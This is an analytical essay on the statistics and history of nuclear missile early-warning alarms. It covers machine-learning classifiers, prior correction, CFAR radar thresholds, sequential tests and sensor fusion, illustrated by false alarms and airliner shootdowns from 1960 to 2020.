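Developers can train a machine-learning network to recognize rocket exhaust using sensor recordings of real launches from missile tests and regional wars. But nobody has sensor recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to simulate one.

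A simulated attack contains what its designers expected. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the false attacks at Moorestown in 1962 and at NORAD in November 1979 looked just like what training had taught operators to expect. The 1979 alarm involved more than someone loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, software for testing the computers with a simulated Soviet attack somehow got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that the precise failure could not be reproduced. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. A classifier trained on similar simulations would probably have given that display a very high score, because it closely matched the training data.

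Simulation also distorts a network's confidence. Developers often train a network on equal numbers of rare and ordinary events, because otherwise it can score well by never raising an alarm. If half the training examples are attacks, a confidence of 99 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. The chance of attack is then about 9 per cent with the crisis prior of one in a thousand, and about 0.01 per cent with the calm prior. Software can correct for this if its designers know the true prior, but it is harder to correct for real conditions that differ from the training data.

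On 5 October 1960, within its first weeks or months of service, the warning radar at Thule reported dozens of Soviet missiles, and NORAD went to its highest level of alert. The radar was detecting the moon as it rose over Norway. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War*, nobody had considered this problem during the design, and it came to light only in use. Engineers fixed it within weeks. The radar had been working properly, as had the Soviet satellite that gave a false alarm in 1983 because of sunlight.

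Hand-written rules failed in those cases too, but machine learning makes the cause of a failure harder to find. Engineers could work out why the radar had treated an echo from the moon as a mass of missiles. A trained network also has to give an unfamiliar object some score, but the reasons for that score are spread over millions of numbers, and it may look the same as a score for a familiar object.

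The noisier detector's confidence score can be far off if its software uses the correct prior for a crisis but still assumes the noise level from calm periods.

| Score | Confidence displayed | Actual chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4.15 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 19% |
| 6 | 99.998% | 82% |

A commander who acted on a displayed confidence of 99.4 per cent would be wrong about four times in five. The score still rises with the danger, so the software ranks the evidence correctly, but the percentages are no longer accurate probabilities.

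Testing can uncover only part of this. To show with 95 per cent confidence that false alarms are as rare as assumed in the worked example's crisis setting, an engineer would need about 180,000 days of data, or roughly 500 years, without a false alarm. Because sensors take many readings a day, engineers can collect data on calm conditions faster, but they cannot make crisis days come more often.

Enemies can also choose inputs to defeat a classifier. In 1997 and 1998, the American missile defence programme flew sensors past a mock warhead and other objects, and the sensors could not tell some of the objects from the warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) reports that later interception tests used decoys that did not look like the warhead and were easy to distinguish. A success rate from those tests would overstate performance against an enemy trying to deceive the system. Decoys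 matter less for early warning, because satellites detect a missile before it releases any, but they can still confuse radar counts of warheads, which could determine how leaders interpret the attack.

False data may be an easier way to deceive a warning system. *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence*, an explainer from the Bavarian research institute bidt, warns that attackers could feed false data into a system or use deepfakes to impersonate superiors in the conference that assesses an alarm. A similar deception may have occurred in 1962. The CIA had told Oleg Penkovsky, its agent in Moscow, to signal an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, each with only the sound of breathing. When the signal came on 2 November, the CIA did not know that Penkovsky had been under arrest for 11 days. It remains unclear why the KGB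 used the code.

According to the same explainer, staff will have too little time to check AI outputs and "can only believe what the machine delivers". That goes too far if people can still check the sensors directly. In 1979 officers asked a radar site and looked at the satellite data, and ended the conference after six minutes. Whether crews can still do this depends on how designers combine the sensors, and Chinese research gives some reason to worry about it.

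### Chinese hopes for AI

The Pentagon judged in December 2025 that China has several large warning radars and a set of infrared satellites, which would let it launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead explodes. China therefore has the equipment for dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two different types of sensor. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2026 analysis of Chinese military and technical writing, Richter and Tom argue that China probably does not require such confirmation.

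They find that Chinese experts know about false alarms but mostly propose technical remedies. Three researchers suggested combining several radar scans before declaring a detection. Staff at the Air Force Early Warning Academy studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Several analysts expect AI to improve the data, help separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Researchers, including some at a missile test complex in Xinjiang, have worked on fusion, which merges measurements from many sensors into a single judgement about whether an object is a missile.

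These writers seem to value speed more than caution. Richter and Tom cite a 2018 review of 904 technical writings on AI by Chinese writers, who worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. They also mention an official at a missile research academy who was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Others urge restraint. In the military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, an expert used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

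The evidence that China would act on one kind of sensor is thin. It comes from engineering papers, and no state would publish its rules for authorising a nuclear launch there. Richter and Tom acknowledge that outsiders can't judge this with high confidence, and that a military can fuse data and still require two kinds of sensor before acting. They would change their view if they saw separate algorithms for each type of sensor, fused results used only as advice, or more discussion of false alarms among leaders, but they found few such signs.

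Their technical concern is more persuasive. Once software has merged satellite and radar data into one result, an operator may be unable to tell which sensor detected what. In 1962, NORAD gave the Laredo report too much weight because it didn't know which station had sent it, but it could have found out by asking the caller.

### What fusion can and cannot do

The Chinese researchers are right that fusion can reduce both kinds of error. Richter and Tom accept that it can lessen the effect of noise in any one sensor, keep the system working when a sensor fails, and speed up detection. A rule that both sensors must raise an alarm discards information, because it ignores a radar reading just below the cutoff even when the satellite reading is overwhelming.

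To show the size of the gain, the table below splits the worked example's detector into two weaker, independent sensors, a satellite and a radar. Each sensor's curves for attack and no attack are 4.24 standard deviations apart, and combining the two scores in the best way restores the original separation of 6. The first three rules are each set so that ordinary noise causes one false alarm in 165 years, and the last has slightly fewer. The final column shows what happens if one of the two sensors develops a gross fault once a year and gives a score of 8, far above any normal reading.

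| The alarm sounds when | Attacks missed | False alarms from the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty sensor alone passes its cutoff | 46% | One a year |
| Both sensors pass their own cutoffs | 11% | One in 245 years |
| The combined score passes its cutoff | 3% | One a year |
| The combined score passes and each sensor scores at least 2 | 4.5% | One in 44 years |

Fusion clearly handles ordinary noise better than requiring two separate alarms. But it is no better than a single sensor when one sensor fails badly, because one extreme score can push the total over the alert threshold. Most of the false alarms described above came from failures of this kind. The last rule keeps nearly all the benefit of fusion and removes most of the damage from faults, as long as the software keeps each sensor's score and shows it to the crew.

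A trained network could learn a similar rule, but only if its training data included realistic faults. A simulation in which every sensor works would reward the network for relying on extreme scores.

The figures also assume that the sensors fail independently, so they do not cover a computer fault like NORAD's in 1980. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, by a safety engineer with close to 40 years in the field, attributes the lack of any disaster so far mostly to very conservative design, and warns against tempting but untrustworthy new techniques. That is generous to the old systems, given how the errors of 28 October 1962 ended, but the argument is still a reason to keep the separate sensor displays and the telephone lines when sensor fusion is introduced.

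If an alert requires a minimum score from each sensor, an attacker could prevent one by blinding the radar, even if the satellite clearly detected the missiles. Designers could waive the minimum for any sensor that stops working, but equipment breaks down so often that the system would then frequently rely on one sensor.

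## Methods that adjust a threshold automatically

Existing software can adjust a detection threshold without an officer's input. The main methods respond to different things, such as sensor noise, the prior probability of a threat or the time left to decide, so they can move the same threshold in opposite directions during a single crisis.

### Radars that follow the noise

A radar sorts its echoes by distance into cells, and its software decides whether the power in each cell comes from an object or from noise. In the standard model, the chance that noise power exceeds k times its average is e^(−k), so a threshold at 13.8 times the average gives a false alarm in one cell in a million. But the average changes with terrain, weather and jamming. Levanon calculates in *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR)*, lecture slides from Tel Aviv University, that if the threshold stays fixed while the noise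 doubles in amplitude, which quadruples its power, a false-alarm probability of one in 100,000 rises to 5.6 per cent.

Constant-false-alarm-rate detection avoids this by measuring the noise nearby. For each cell it tests, the software skips the closest cells, because a large object may spill into them. It averages the power in N reference cells a little further out and multiplies that average by

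N(P^(−1/N) − 1),

where P is the false-alarm probability the designers will tolerate. The cell counts as a detection if its power exceeds the result. With 16 reference cells and P at one in a million, the multiplier is about 21.9. It is higher than 13.8 because 16 cells give only a rough average. With 56, the number in *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025), it falls to 15.7.

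If the noise quadruples, so does the threshold, and the false-alarm probability stays the same, but the method misses more objects. Another lecture, Purdue University's *Constant False Alarm Rate (CFAR) Detection*, derives a formula for the probability of detection. The table applies that formula to an object whose echo averages 100 times the noise power in quiet conditions.

| | False alarms, quiet | Objects detected, quiet | False alarms, noise power × 4 | Objects detected, noise power × 4 |
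|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 1 cell in a million | 87% | 1 cell in 32 | 88% |
| Adaptive threshold, 16 cells | 1 cell in a million | 81% | 1 cell in a million | 44% |

Political tension is not an input. If a crisis brings jamming, the threshold goes up, whatever the intelligence reports say about an attack.

The most worrying failure for missile warning is masking. The method treats the reference cells as pure noise, but in a mass attack they may hold other missiles, which raise the threshold for their neighbours. By the Purdue formulas, one equally strong object among the 16 reference cells cuts the chance of detection from 81 to 34 per cent, and two cut it to 15 per cent. A radar using this method could therefore detect a lone missile more reliably than any given missile in a tight salvo.

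Levanon describes several fixes. The software can average the cells on each side separately and use the smaller average, which reduces masking but produces more false alarms where quiet ground meets noisy ground. Using the larger average reduces those false alarms but increases masking. A third option is to rank the reference cells and use the one at a fixed place in the ranking, so that a few very strong echoes barely affect the threshold. *CT-CFAR* (2025) presents a detector for cases where stray energy from strong echoes has contaminated the reference cells.

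A constant false-alarm rate has two further limits. It applies to each test, so a radar that tests a million cells per scan at a rate of one in a million will average one false detection per scan. In *Evidence of Absence* (2026), which covers software that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards, a false-alarm limit of 1 per cent per time window produced 58 false alarms an hour, although that figure rests on about six alarms in six minutes of recording. The rate also covers only false alarms caused by noise. In a simulation of infrared satellites in *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026), the exhaust of an intercontinental missile is about 780,000 times as strong as the sensor's noise. At that strength the satellite will not miss it, and the remaining false alarms come from other bright things, such as a lone glint of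 sunlight, which stands out from its neighbours just as a rocket does.

### Correcting a score for a new prior

Tension enters directly in a second method, which takes the score from a trained classifier and corrects it for a prior that has changed since training. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the rule for two classes. In terms of odds it is

corrected odds = odds from the score × (new prior odds ÷ prior odds in training).

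Elkan suggests training on equal numbers of each class when the true prior is unknown. The training odds are then 1, and the rule makes the correction described earlier, which turns a score of 0.99 into about a 9 per cent chance of attack with the crisis prior and 0.01 per cent with the calm one. An officer who judges that the danger has risen could enter a new prior, which would change every later score without retraining the network.

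Correcting the score has the same effect as moving the threshold on the uncorrected score. When a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the uncorrected score has to pass 0.999999 in calm times and 0.999 in the crisis. Both thresholds are therefore in the top thousandth of the scale, where scores are hardest to trust. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a common kind of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to find the cutoff by experiment, which requires labelled examples of both classes.

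The rule also assumes that only the proportions of attacks and non-attacks have changed, and that each still looks as it did in training. Noisier sensors in a crisis break this assumption for non-attacks. An enemy can break it for attacks, for example by disguising a weapon's launch into orbit as a satellite launch. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), the earliest warning would then come when the weapon fires its engine to leave orbit.

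So far the new prior comes from a person. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how software can estimate it from new data without any labels:

1. Start with the prior from training.
2. Correct every score in the new data with that prior.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and take the average as the new prior.
4. Repeat until the number settles.

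They tested this on artificial data with 20 measurements per case. They trained a small neural network on 500 cases of each class and applied it to sets of 1,000 cases in which one class made up anything from 10 to 90 per cent. The procedure settled within five rounds. When that class made up 10 per cent of cases, the procedure estimated 14.7 per cent on average, and correcting the scores with its estimates raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. Correcting them with the true share would have given 94.0 per cent.

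This works because the new data contain members of both classes, which the software in effect counts. In a crisis before an attack, the data contain no attacks to count. The worked detector's typical score on a day without an attack is about 66 million times less probable if an attack is under way, so after any run of such days the best-fitting prior is zero. A system that adopted that prior would suppress every later alert, because zero odds stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Even a small error in the estimate would exceed the difference between the calm and crisis priors, which is a tenth of a percentage point. The estimate for the 10 per cent case was nearly five points too high.

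A fault would cause the opposite failure. Suppose the software had treated each missile on NORAD's screens in November 1979 as an unlabelled case. With 2,200 false missiles and perhaps 20 ordinary launches, it would have estimated that 99 per cent of launches were attacks. Using that estimate as its prior would then have raised its confidence that each of the 2,200 was real.

Saerens and colleagues also mention that one can avoid estimating the prior by using the best rule for the least favourable prior. For the worked detector, with F and M equal, that prior is one half and the cutoff is 3. This rule misses about one attack in 740, but because it ignores how rare attacks are, it also gives a false alarm every two years, which is a serious drawback.

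### Noise and tension at once

A crisis could well raise both the prior and the noise, as in the noisier version of the worked example. The table shows what different automatic rules would do in that case.

| Rule | Cutoff | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct for the prior only | 4.15 | 3% | One a year |
| Hold the calm false-alarm rate constant | 7.95 | 97% | One in 48,000 years |
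| Hold the crisis false-alarm rate constant | 6.23 | 59% | One in 165 years |
| Apply the threshold formula to the current prior and noise | 5.47 | 30% | One in 21 years |

The third row, which corrects for the prior and then scales the cutoff with the noise, still misses about twice as many attacks as the best cutoff. A constant false-alarm rate is a convenient goal for a radar, but more noise means more misses at that rate, and the best compromise allows more false alarms when the detector gets worse. The better design estimates current noise from current data, as the radar method does, but uses the threshold formula to set the false-alarm rate. The warning system can supply the noise estimate, but the prior has to come from another source.

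### Buying accuracy with time

Both of these methods judge the evidence all at once, whereas a sequential test takes readings one by one and decides after each whether to stop. In Abraham Wald's 1945 version, the software multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive readings. It reports an attack if the running product passes an upper limit, dismisses the signal if the product falls below a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved the test optimal when the readings are independent and come from the same source, according to the review in *Universal tradeoff relation between speed, uncertainty, and dissipation in nonequilibrium stationary states* (2021).

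*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (Clerico, Wegel and colleagues, 2026) explains the upper limit through gambling. A player with one coin bets against the claim that nothing is happening. If nothing is happening, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever turning one coin into a million is at most one in a million. Stopping when the product reaches a million therefore keeps the false-alarm probability at or below one in a million, however often anyone checks it. If something is happening, the average time to reach the limit is roughly the logarithm of the limit divided by the information in each reading.

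Suppose a radar takes one reading every ten seconds, and readings are one standard deviation higher on average if a missile is there. Reaching a limit of a million, the likelihood ratio that the worked example requires in calm, takes about 28 readings, or four and a half minutes. A test that always took the same number of readings would need about 50, or more than eight minutes, to catch 99 per cent of missiles with the same one-in-a-million false-alarm probability. Reaching a limit of a thousand, the ratio required in crisis, takes about 14 readings. In this example, using the crisis prior saves more than two minutes, as supporters of a lower threshold hope.

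Those are averages, but a real missile has to be detected by a deadline. Clerico and colleagues found that if only detections before a fixed deadline count, and earlier ones count no more than later ones, the best test for normally distributed readings uses every reading and decides at the end. For the imaginary radar, this gives the following chances of detection.

| Time for readings | False-alarm probability of 1 in a million | False-alarm probability of 1 in a thousand |
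|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10% | 65% |
| 5 minutes | 77% | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

Moving the threshold makes a very large difference at two minutes and almost none at ten. If this pattern holds for real radars, the argument over crisis thresholds is mostly about submarine-launched missiles, for which Marsh estimates a president would have three minutes at best. For land-based missiles, waiting works nearly as well as lowering the threshold.

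Deciding only at the deadline is useless if people need time to respond, so a realistic test gives earlier detections more value. The limits then change shape. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017), a study of paid workers who label data, replaces Wald's flat upper limit with one that never rises and can fall as the last permitted answer approaches. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) finds that the limit may rise, fall or jump if the deadline is uncertain, as when nobody yet knows where a missile will land.

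A threshold that falls as a deadline approaches is suspect in a warning system, because the software would accept its weakest evidence at the last moment, when nobody has time to check it. The fall is justified only if deciding late is nearly as bad as missing an attack. That may be true of moving bombers off a runway, but it is not true of a launch by a state whose submarines would survive, so software for that decision should let the deadline pass.

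Sequential tests have a more basic weakness: they require independent readings. Thule's radar would have received an echo from the moon on scan after scan, and software that treated each echo as new evidence would have crossed any alert threshold within a few minutes. Extra readings from one sensor average out random noise, but a repeated error looks like confirmation. Telephoning another site is therefore more useful than spending the same time on further scans.

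Quickest change detection is a related family of methods for detecting when the statistics of a continuous data stream have changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces it to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits, so they were slow to reveal small changes. E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum instead. This method adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes two dangers, being "trigger-happy" and detecting a change only after a long delay.

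Albert Shiryaev's rival method starts from the prior discussed in earlier sections, the chance that the change will arrive in any given period. According to *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016), Page's sum can replace Shiryaev's method when nobody can define that prior. The threshold for Page's sum is based on the average time between false alarms, which a warning centre can measure.

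Shiryaev's method takes a long time to detect small changes. In an example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, a stream's average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the method needs about 500 more readings to detect it. At one reading every ten seconds, that takes nearly an hour and a half, which is far too long for an incoming missile but quick enough for detecting that a radar has become noisier since yesterday. This may be the best use of the method in missile warning, because crews have years of ordinary data for comparison and can confirm a suspected change by inspecting the equipment.

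### When to warn of Pearl Harbor

Blum and Paté-Cornell's model determines when to issue an alert as well as how much evidence to require. Every half-day, the software recalculates the expected loss from each type of alert at each future time. The analyst issues an alert if doing so now has the lowest expected loss, and otherwise waits for another signal.

To model the attack on Pearl Harbor, Blum and Paté-Cornell divided a map of the Pacific into triangles 648 nautical miles on a side and started the Japanese carriers near their home port on 27 November 1941. The carriers could head for any of six targets, either immediately or with delays. After the diplomatic breakdown of late November, the model gave Manila Bay an 86 per cent chance of being the target and Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies, 9.5 per cent. Every later signal was silence, which in the model had a probability of 0.8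 if the carriers were in home waters or on the open ocean, 0.5 if they were near most targets and 0.2 if they were near the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific.

The assumed losses determined the result. Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from an unannounced raid on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001. An alert needed two days' lead to be useful. They also discounted later losses by 1.5 per cent a day because American commanders wanted to delay war, which gave the analyst a reason to wait. With these figures, the model issued an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack, when the probability of an attack there within the next few days was too small to show on their graph. Even on 5 December, the chance of a raid in the following four days was only about half a per cent.

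That result is weak evidence that the method works. Blum and Paté-Cornell say that their figures for losses and lead times rest on their own sense of history, not on documents. They found the result sensitive to the loss from a raid and less sensitive to small changes in the loss from an alert, but a much larger change in the latter would matter. If the loss from an alert had been a hundredth of the loss from the raid, a half per cent chance of a raid would not have justified an alert, and the model would not have recommended one by 5 December, the last day on which a warning could have helped. The model was also tested on only one case, whose outcome was already known. Running it through the quiet months of 1941 would show how often it recommended a needless alert, which matters more for a nuclear version than whether it would have warned of the raid.

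The assumptions about movement matter too. The model's estimated chance of an attack by 11 December was 57 per cent if the carriers had orders to go straight to Oahu, but 3 per cent if their orders allowed delays. Reaching the alert took about 14,000 probability assessments, although simple rules generated most of them. Analysts cannot use the model to detect errors in its starting probabilities or to anticipate an attack nobody has imagined. An American army study of July 1941 did not include Hawaii among the five likely Japanese objectives it listed. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because of later reports that Japan might act "unpredictably".

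In missile warning, a half-day cycle suits decisions to call in staff or send submarines to sea, but it is much too slow for a missile already in flight. Within those limits, recalculating the threshold as beliefs change is still a useful idea. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) applies it to ageing bridges. After each new set of measurements, the software updates its estimate of the bridge's condition, simulates the expected total cost for a range of warning thresholds and adopts the threshold with the lowest. It warns the bridge manager only if the predicted risk is above that threshold. Bridges are an easier subject than missile warning because engineers can inspect a bridge after a warning, and because a bridge, unlike an adversary, cannot learn the threshold and adapt to it.

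### Errors that nobody sees

Many recent adaptive systems depend on feedback from inspecting alerts. In hospitals, doctors confirm or dismiss each alert. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that the share of alerts that were correct rose from 25 per cent for the weakest to 66 per cent for the strongest, so a hospital could pick the share it wants and set the threshold to match. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) points out that real attacks are rare among computer security alerts. This makes the problem harder for security teams, but their analysts do find real intrusions and can learn from them.

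A missile warning system has never had a correct alert of a nuclear attack, so the share of such alerts that were correct is zero at every threshold anyone has tried. A hospital's method could not use that share to choose between thresholds. Public health offers a closer parallel. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (2025) describes a trial in which reviewers who saw only uninteresting alerts could not tell whether the day was calm or the thresholds were wrong. A quiet year at a missile warning centre would leave staff with the same uncertainty.

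Missile crews get partial feedback. Test launches and regional wars show whether the sensors detect and track rockets correctly, and crews eventually find out when an alarm of attack was false. But they get no feedback on missed attacks. A program that learned from its mistakes would therefore learn only from false alarms, each of which would be a reason to raise the threshold. Left alone for long enough, it would stop giving alerts. People may drift the same way. NORAD tightened its rules after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, though it had good reasons to. Any threshold that adapts from experience needs a fixed upper limit, based on a judgement about missed attacks and not on the record.

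A threshold can be set from a false-alarm budget using only ordinary data, without examples of attack. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) tests this on rare episodes in financial markets, setting the threshold on one set of data and keeping it fixed on another. With budgets of half, one and two false alerts a year per security, the best-documented model caught 11.5, 24.1 and 42.5 per cent of episodes. The actual false-alert rates were 0.61, 1.03 and 1.64, because the scores differed between the two sets of data, and a move from calm to crisis could produce a much larger gap. A warning centre could measure its false alerts in the same way, but it has no attacks on which to measure the share it would catch.

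## How crews and commanders act on alerts under tension

Software can change an alert threshold, but an alert has no effect until a crew believes it. Tension can lead crews to dismiss alarms, which in effect raises the threshold, or to treat every unidentified track as hostile, which lowers it.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites reported a launch from the United States. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was running the shift at Serpukhov-15, the satellite control centre south-west of Moscow. Within minutes the computer had counted more launches and issued a "missile attack" warning, which went up the chain of command automatically. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the screens showed five missiles and the highest possible reliability rating. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software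 and found nothing wrong. Petrov still reported that the alarm was false, and a commission later blamed software that had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig draws on Petrov's account to give three reasons why he doubted the alert. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, even though relations were tense. A real American strike would have involved far more missiles. The system had also entered service only nine months earlier, and false alarms were a known problem. Chatham House adds that the reliability rating made Petrov suspicious, because the system was not technically capable of such certainty. All the missiles seemed to come from one base, and no radar had confirmed them. Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and was on duty only because a colleague was ill.

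Accounts differ on whether operators were able to check the computer's warning against the satellites' raw picture. In Podvig's account, they looked and saw no launch, which would have been good evidence against an attack. Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented any visual check, in which case the picture was no evidence either way. Readings from other satellites matched the first warning, but if the same software had processed them, they were hardly independent.

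An invented example shows how much the small number of missiles may have mattered. Suppose the chance of attack that night was one in a thousand, the crisis prior used in earlier sections, and a system this new gave such a false alarm on one night in 100. The alarm alone would put the chance of attack at about 9 per cent. If only one American attack in 50 would open with five missiles from one base, while half of all false alarms look that small, the chance falls to about 0.4 per cent.

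Petrov later put the odds at 50/50, which is much more alarming, but his report of a false alarm was still defensible. If the attack was real, the radars would soon have detected it, and by Podvig's account Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching. Wrongly reporting a false alarm would therefore have lost some preparation time, while wrongly reporting an attack would have put frightened leaders on a conference call. In the threshold formula, M was small for this decision and F could have been large, so 50/50 odds did not justify reporting an attack, although Petrov could not know what those above him would do.

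Podvig thinks people have somewhat exaggerated the danger of Petrov's false alarm. Three headquarters stood above Petrov's: the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, and there is no evidence that anyone there considered acting on this one. The worst likely result was a preliminary command, which is not a launch order. Chatham House writes that the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. Podvig's case is stronger because it follows the launch procedure, and Chatham House itself believes that the Soviet posture was not launch on warning. But the record is thin, so the lack of evidence that the General Staff considered acting is only weak reassurance.

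Chatham House and Podvig also disagree about how tension affected Soviet responses to alarms. Chatham House argues that Soviet officials had feared an unprovoked attack for some time, so the warning seemed more credible than it would have at other stages of the Cold War. Podvig argues that Soviet officers expected nuclear war to come only after a long crisis or a conventional war, which helped them dismiss alarms. Both could be true of different people, since the KGB officers working on RYaN were looking for a surprise attack, while Petrov was not expecting one.

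If Podvig is right, hostile relations alone did not make crews much readier to believe an alarm, because they expected an attack to follow a long crisis. In October 1962, when such a crisis was under way, the same expectation would have made them readier to believe a false alarm. Petrov's first reason for doubt would not have applied then. His other two would have, as long as the false alarm showed only a small attack and the system was still new enough to doubt.

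An incident from the mid-1970s shows how far this scepticism went. A technical fault sent a combat alert order to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one, at division level, obeyed it. The others recognised the order as a mistake. That was fortunate, but command centres that disregard an unexpected order might also disregard a real one.

On 1 September 1983, three and a half weeks before Petrov's alarm, another part of the Soviet air defences made the opposite choice. Korean Air Lines Flight 007 had strayed off course towards the Kamchatka Peninsula, near an American reconnaissance plane that Soviet radars were tracking. The radar operators lost the American plane and picked up the airliner instead. The fighter pilot sent to intercept it reported flashing lights, which should have suggested that it was not a spy plane, but nobody on the ground reacted. The pilot was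 ordered to fire, and all 269 people on the airliner died.

Tension was about the same on both nights. The responses may have differed because an intruding American spy plane fitted what the air defence officers expected, while five missiles from one base did not fit Petrov's idea of an American attack.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains what the crew was thinking.

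After an attack on the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, American captains in the Gulf received new rules stressing that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Intelligence reports had warned of an unusual attack around the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The day before Flight 655 took off from there, another American ship had warned an F-14 away. When the flight took off, the *Vincennes* was already in a gunfight with Iranian boats.

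The flight lasted seven minutes. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles. Early on, an operator picked up an identification signal that Iranian F-14s used. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed the equipment, which did not follow the airliner automatically, at the airfield. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the F-14 label. The crew called the aircraft repeatedly on military and emergency frequencies and got no answer.

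Then, with the aircraft between 15 and 12 miles away, an operator reported that it was losing altitude. About 20 to 30 seconds later, Rogers decided to fire. The airliner was actually climbing, and Aegis, the ship's radar and combat computer system, had recorded its height accurately. Three other crew members also believed it was descending, though investigators could not tell whether they had concluded this independently.

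The crew's mistaken beliefs about the plane persisted after the engagement. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the plane was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators found that it was climbing, inside the corridor and flying more slowly.

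In defending Rogers, Crowe argued that without the F-14 label the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe also doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive. If he was right, the information on the screens mattered less than the initial assumption that the contact was hostile, and almost nothing short of positive identification could have saved the aircraft.

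Crowe also listed six problems that Rogers could not discount: the gunfight, the take-off from a military airfield, the course straight towards the ship, the lack of electronic emissions that would identify the aircraft, the unanswered calls and the shortage of time. The gunfight was a good reason to raise the prior probability that the aircraft was hostile. The airfield and the course were much weaker evidence, because every airliner leaving Bandar Abbas used the same airfield and the ship was close to a civilian route, and the shortage of time was not evidence of what the aircraft was.

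The threshold formula gives a rough idea of how sure Rogers needed to be. If a captain expected an attack to kill 37 sailors, as the one on the *Stark* did, and weighed their lives equally with those of 290 people on an airliner, firing would require about 89 per cent confidence that the aircraft was attacking. Giving the crew's lives ten times the weight would lower that to 44 per cent. A captain who feared losing the whole ship would accept a lower level of confidence, and one who never seriously considered that the aircraft might be an airliner would leave the 290 deaths out of the calculation.

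Crowe recommended that the large display show directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and that a senior officer confirm important late reports before the captain relied on them. Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci promised new displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The display change seems sensible, since accurate data had reached the ship but was lost between the computer and the captain, though it would not have changed the rule that an unknown aircraft was treated as hostile until somebody proved otherwise.

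### Ukraine International Airlines 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American positions in Iraq and waited for a counterstrike. A few hours later, equipment at an air-defence unit near Tehran gave the operator false information, and the unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner just after takeoff, killing all 176 people on board.

The unit had moved that morning, and its crew had not realigned the radar or noticed the error in six hours of operation. The Ukrainian Week's *Iran report on downed Ukrainian jet blames misaligned air defence system* gives Iran's figure for the error as 107 degrees, and the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), based partly on secret intelligence, gives 105. The airliner was coming from the international airport to the south-east, but on the operator's screen it would have seemed to approach from the south-west,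 the direction of Iraq, where an American attack might well have come from.

As with the radars watching Cuba in 1962, the crisis both raised the chance of attack and introduced the fault. Suppose that one battery in 20 is misaligned after a hurried move. At least one airliner in 20 would then look like an attacker from Iraq, so a real attacker would be at most 20 times as likely as an airliner to produce this picture. At that ratio, an operator who expected one track in 20 to be hostile would put the chance of an attack at about even. An operator who expected one in 10,000, as in peacetime, would put it at 0.2 per cent.

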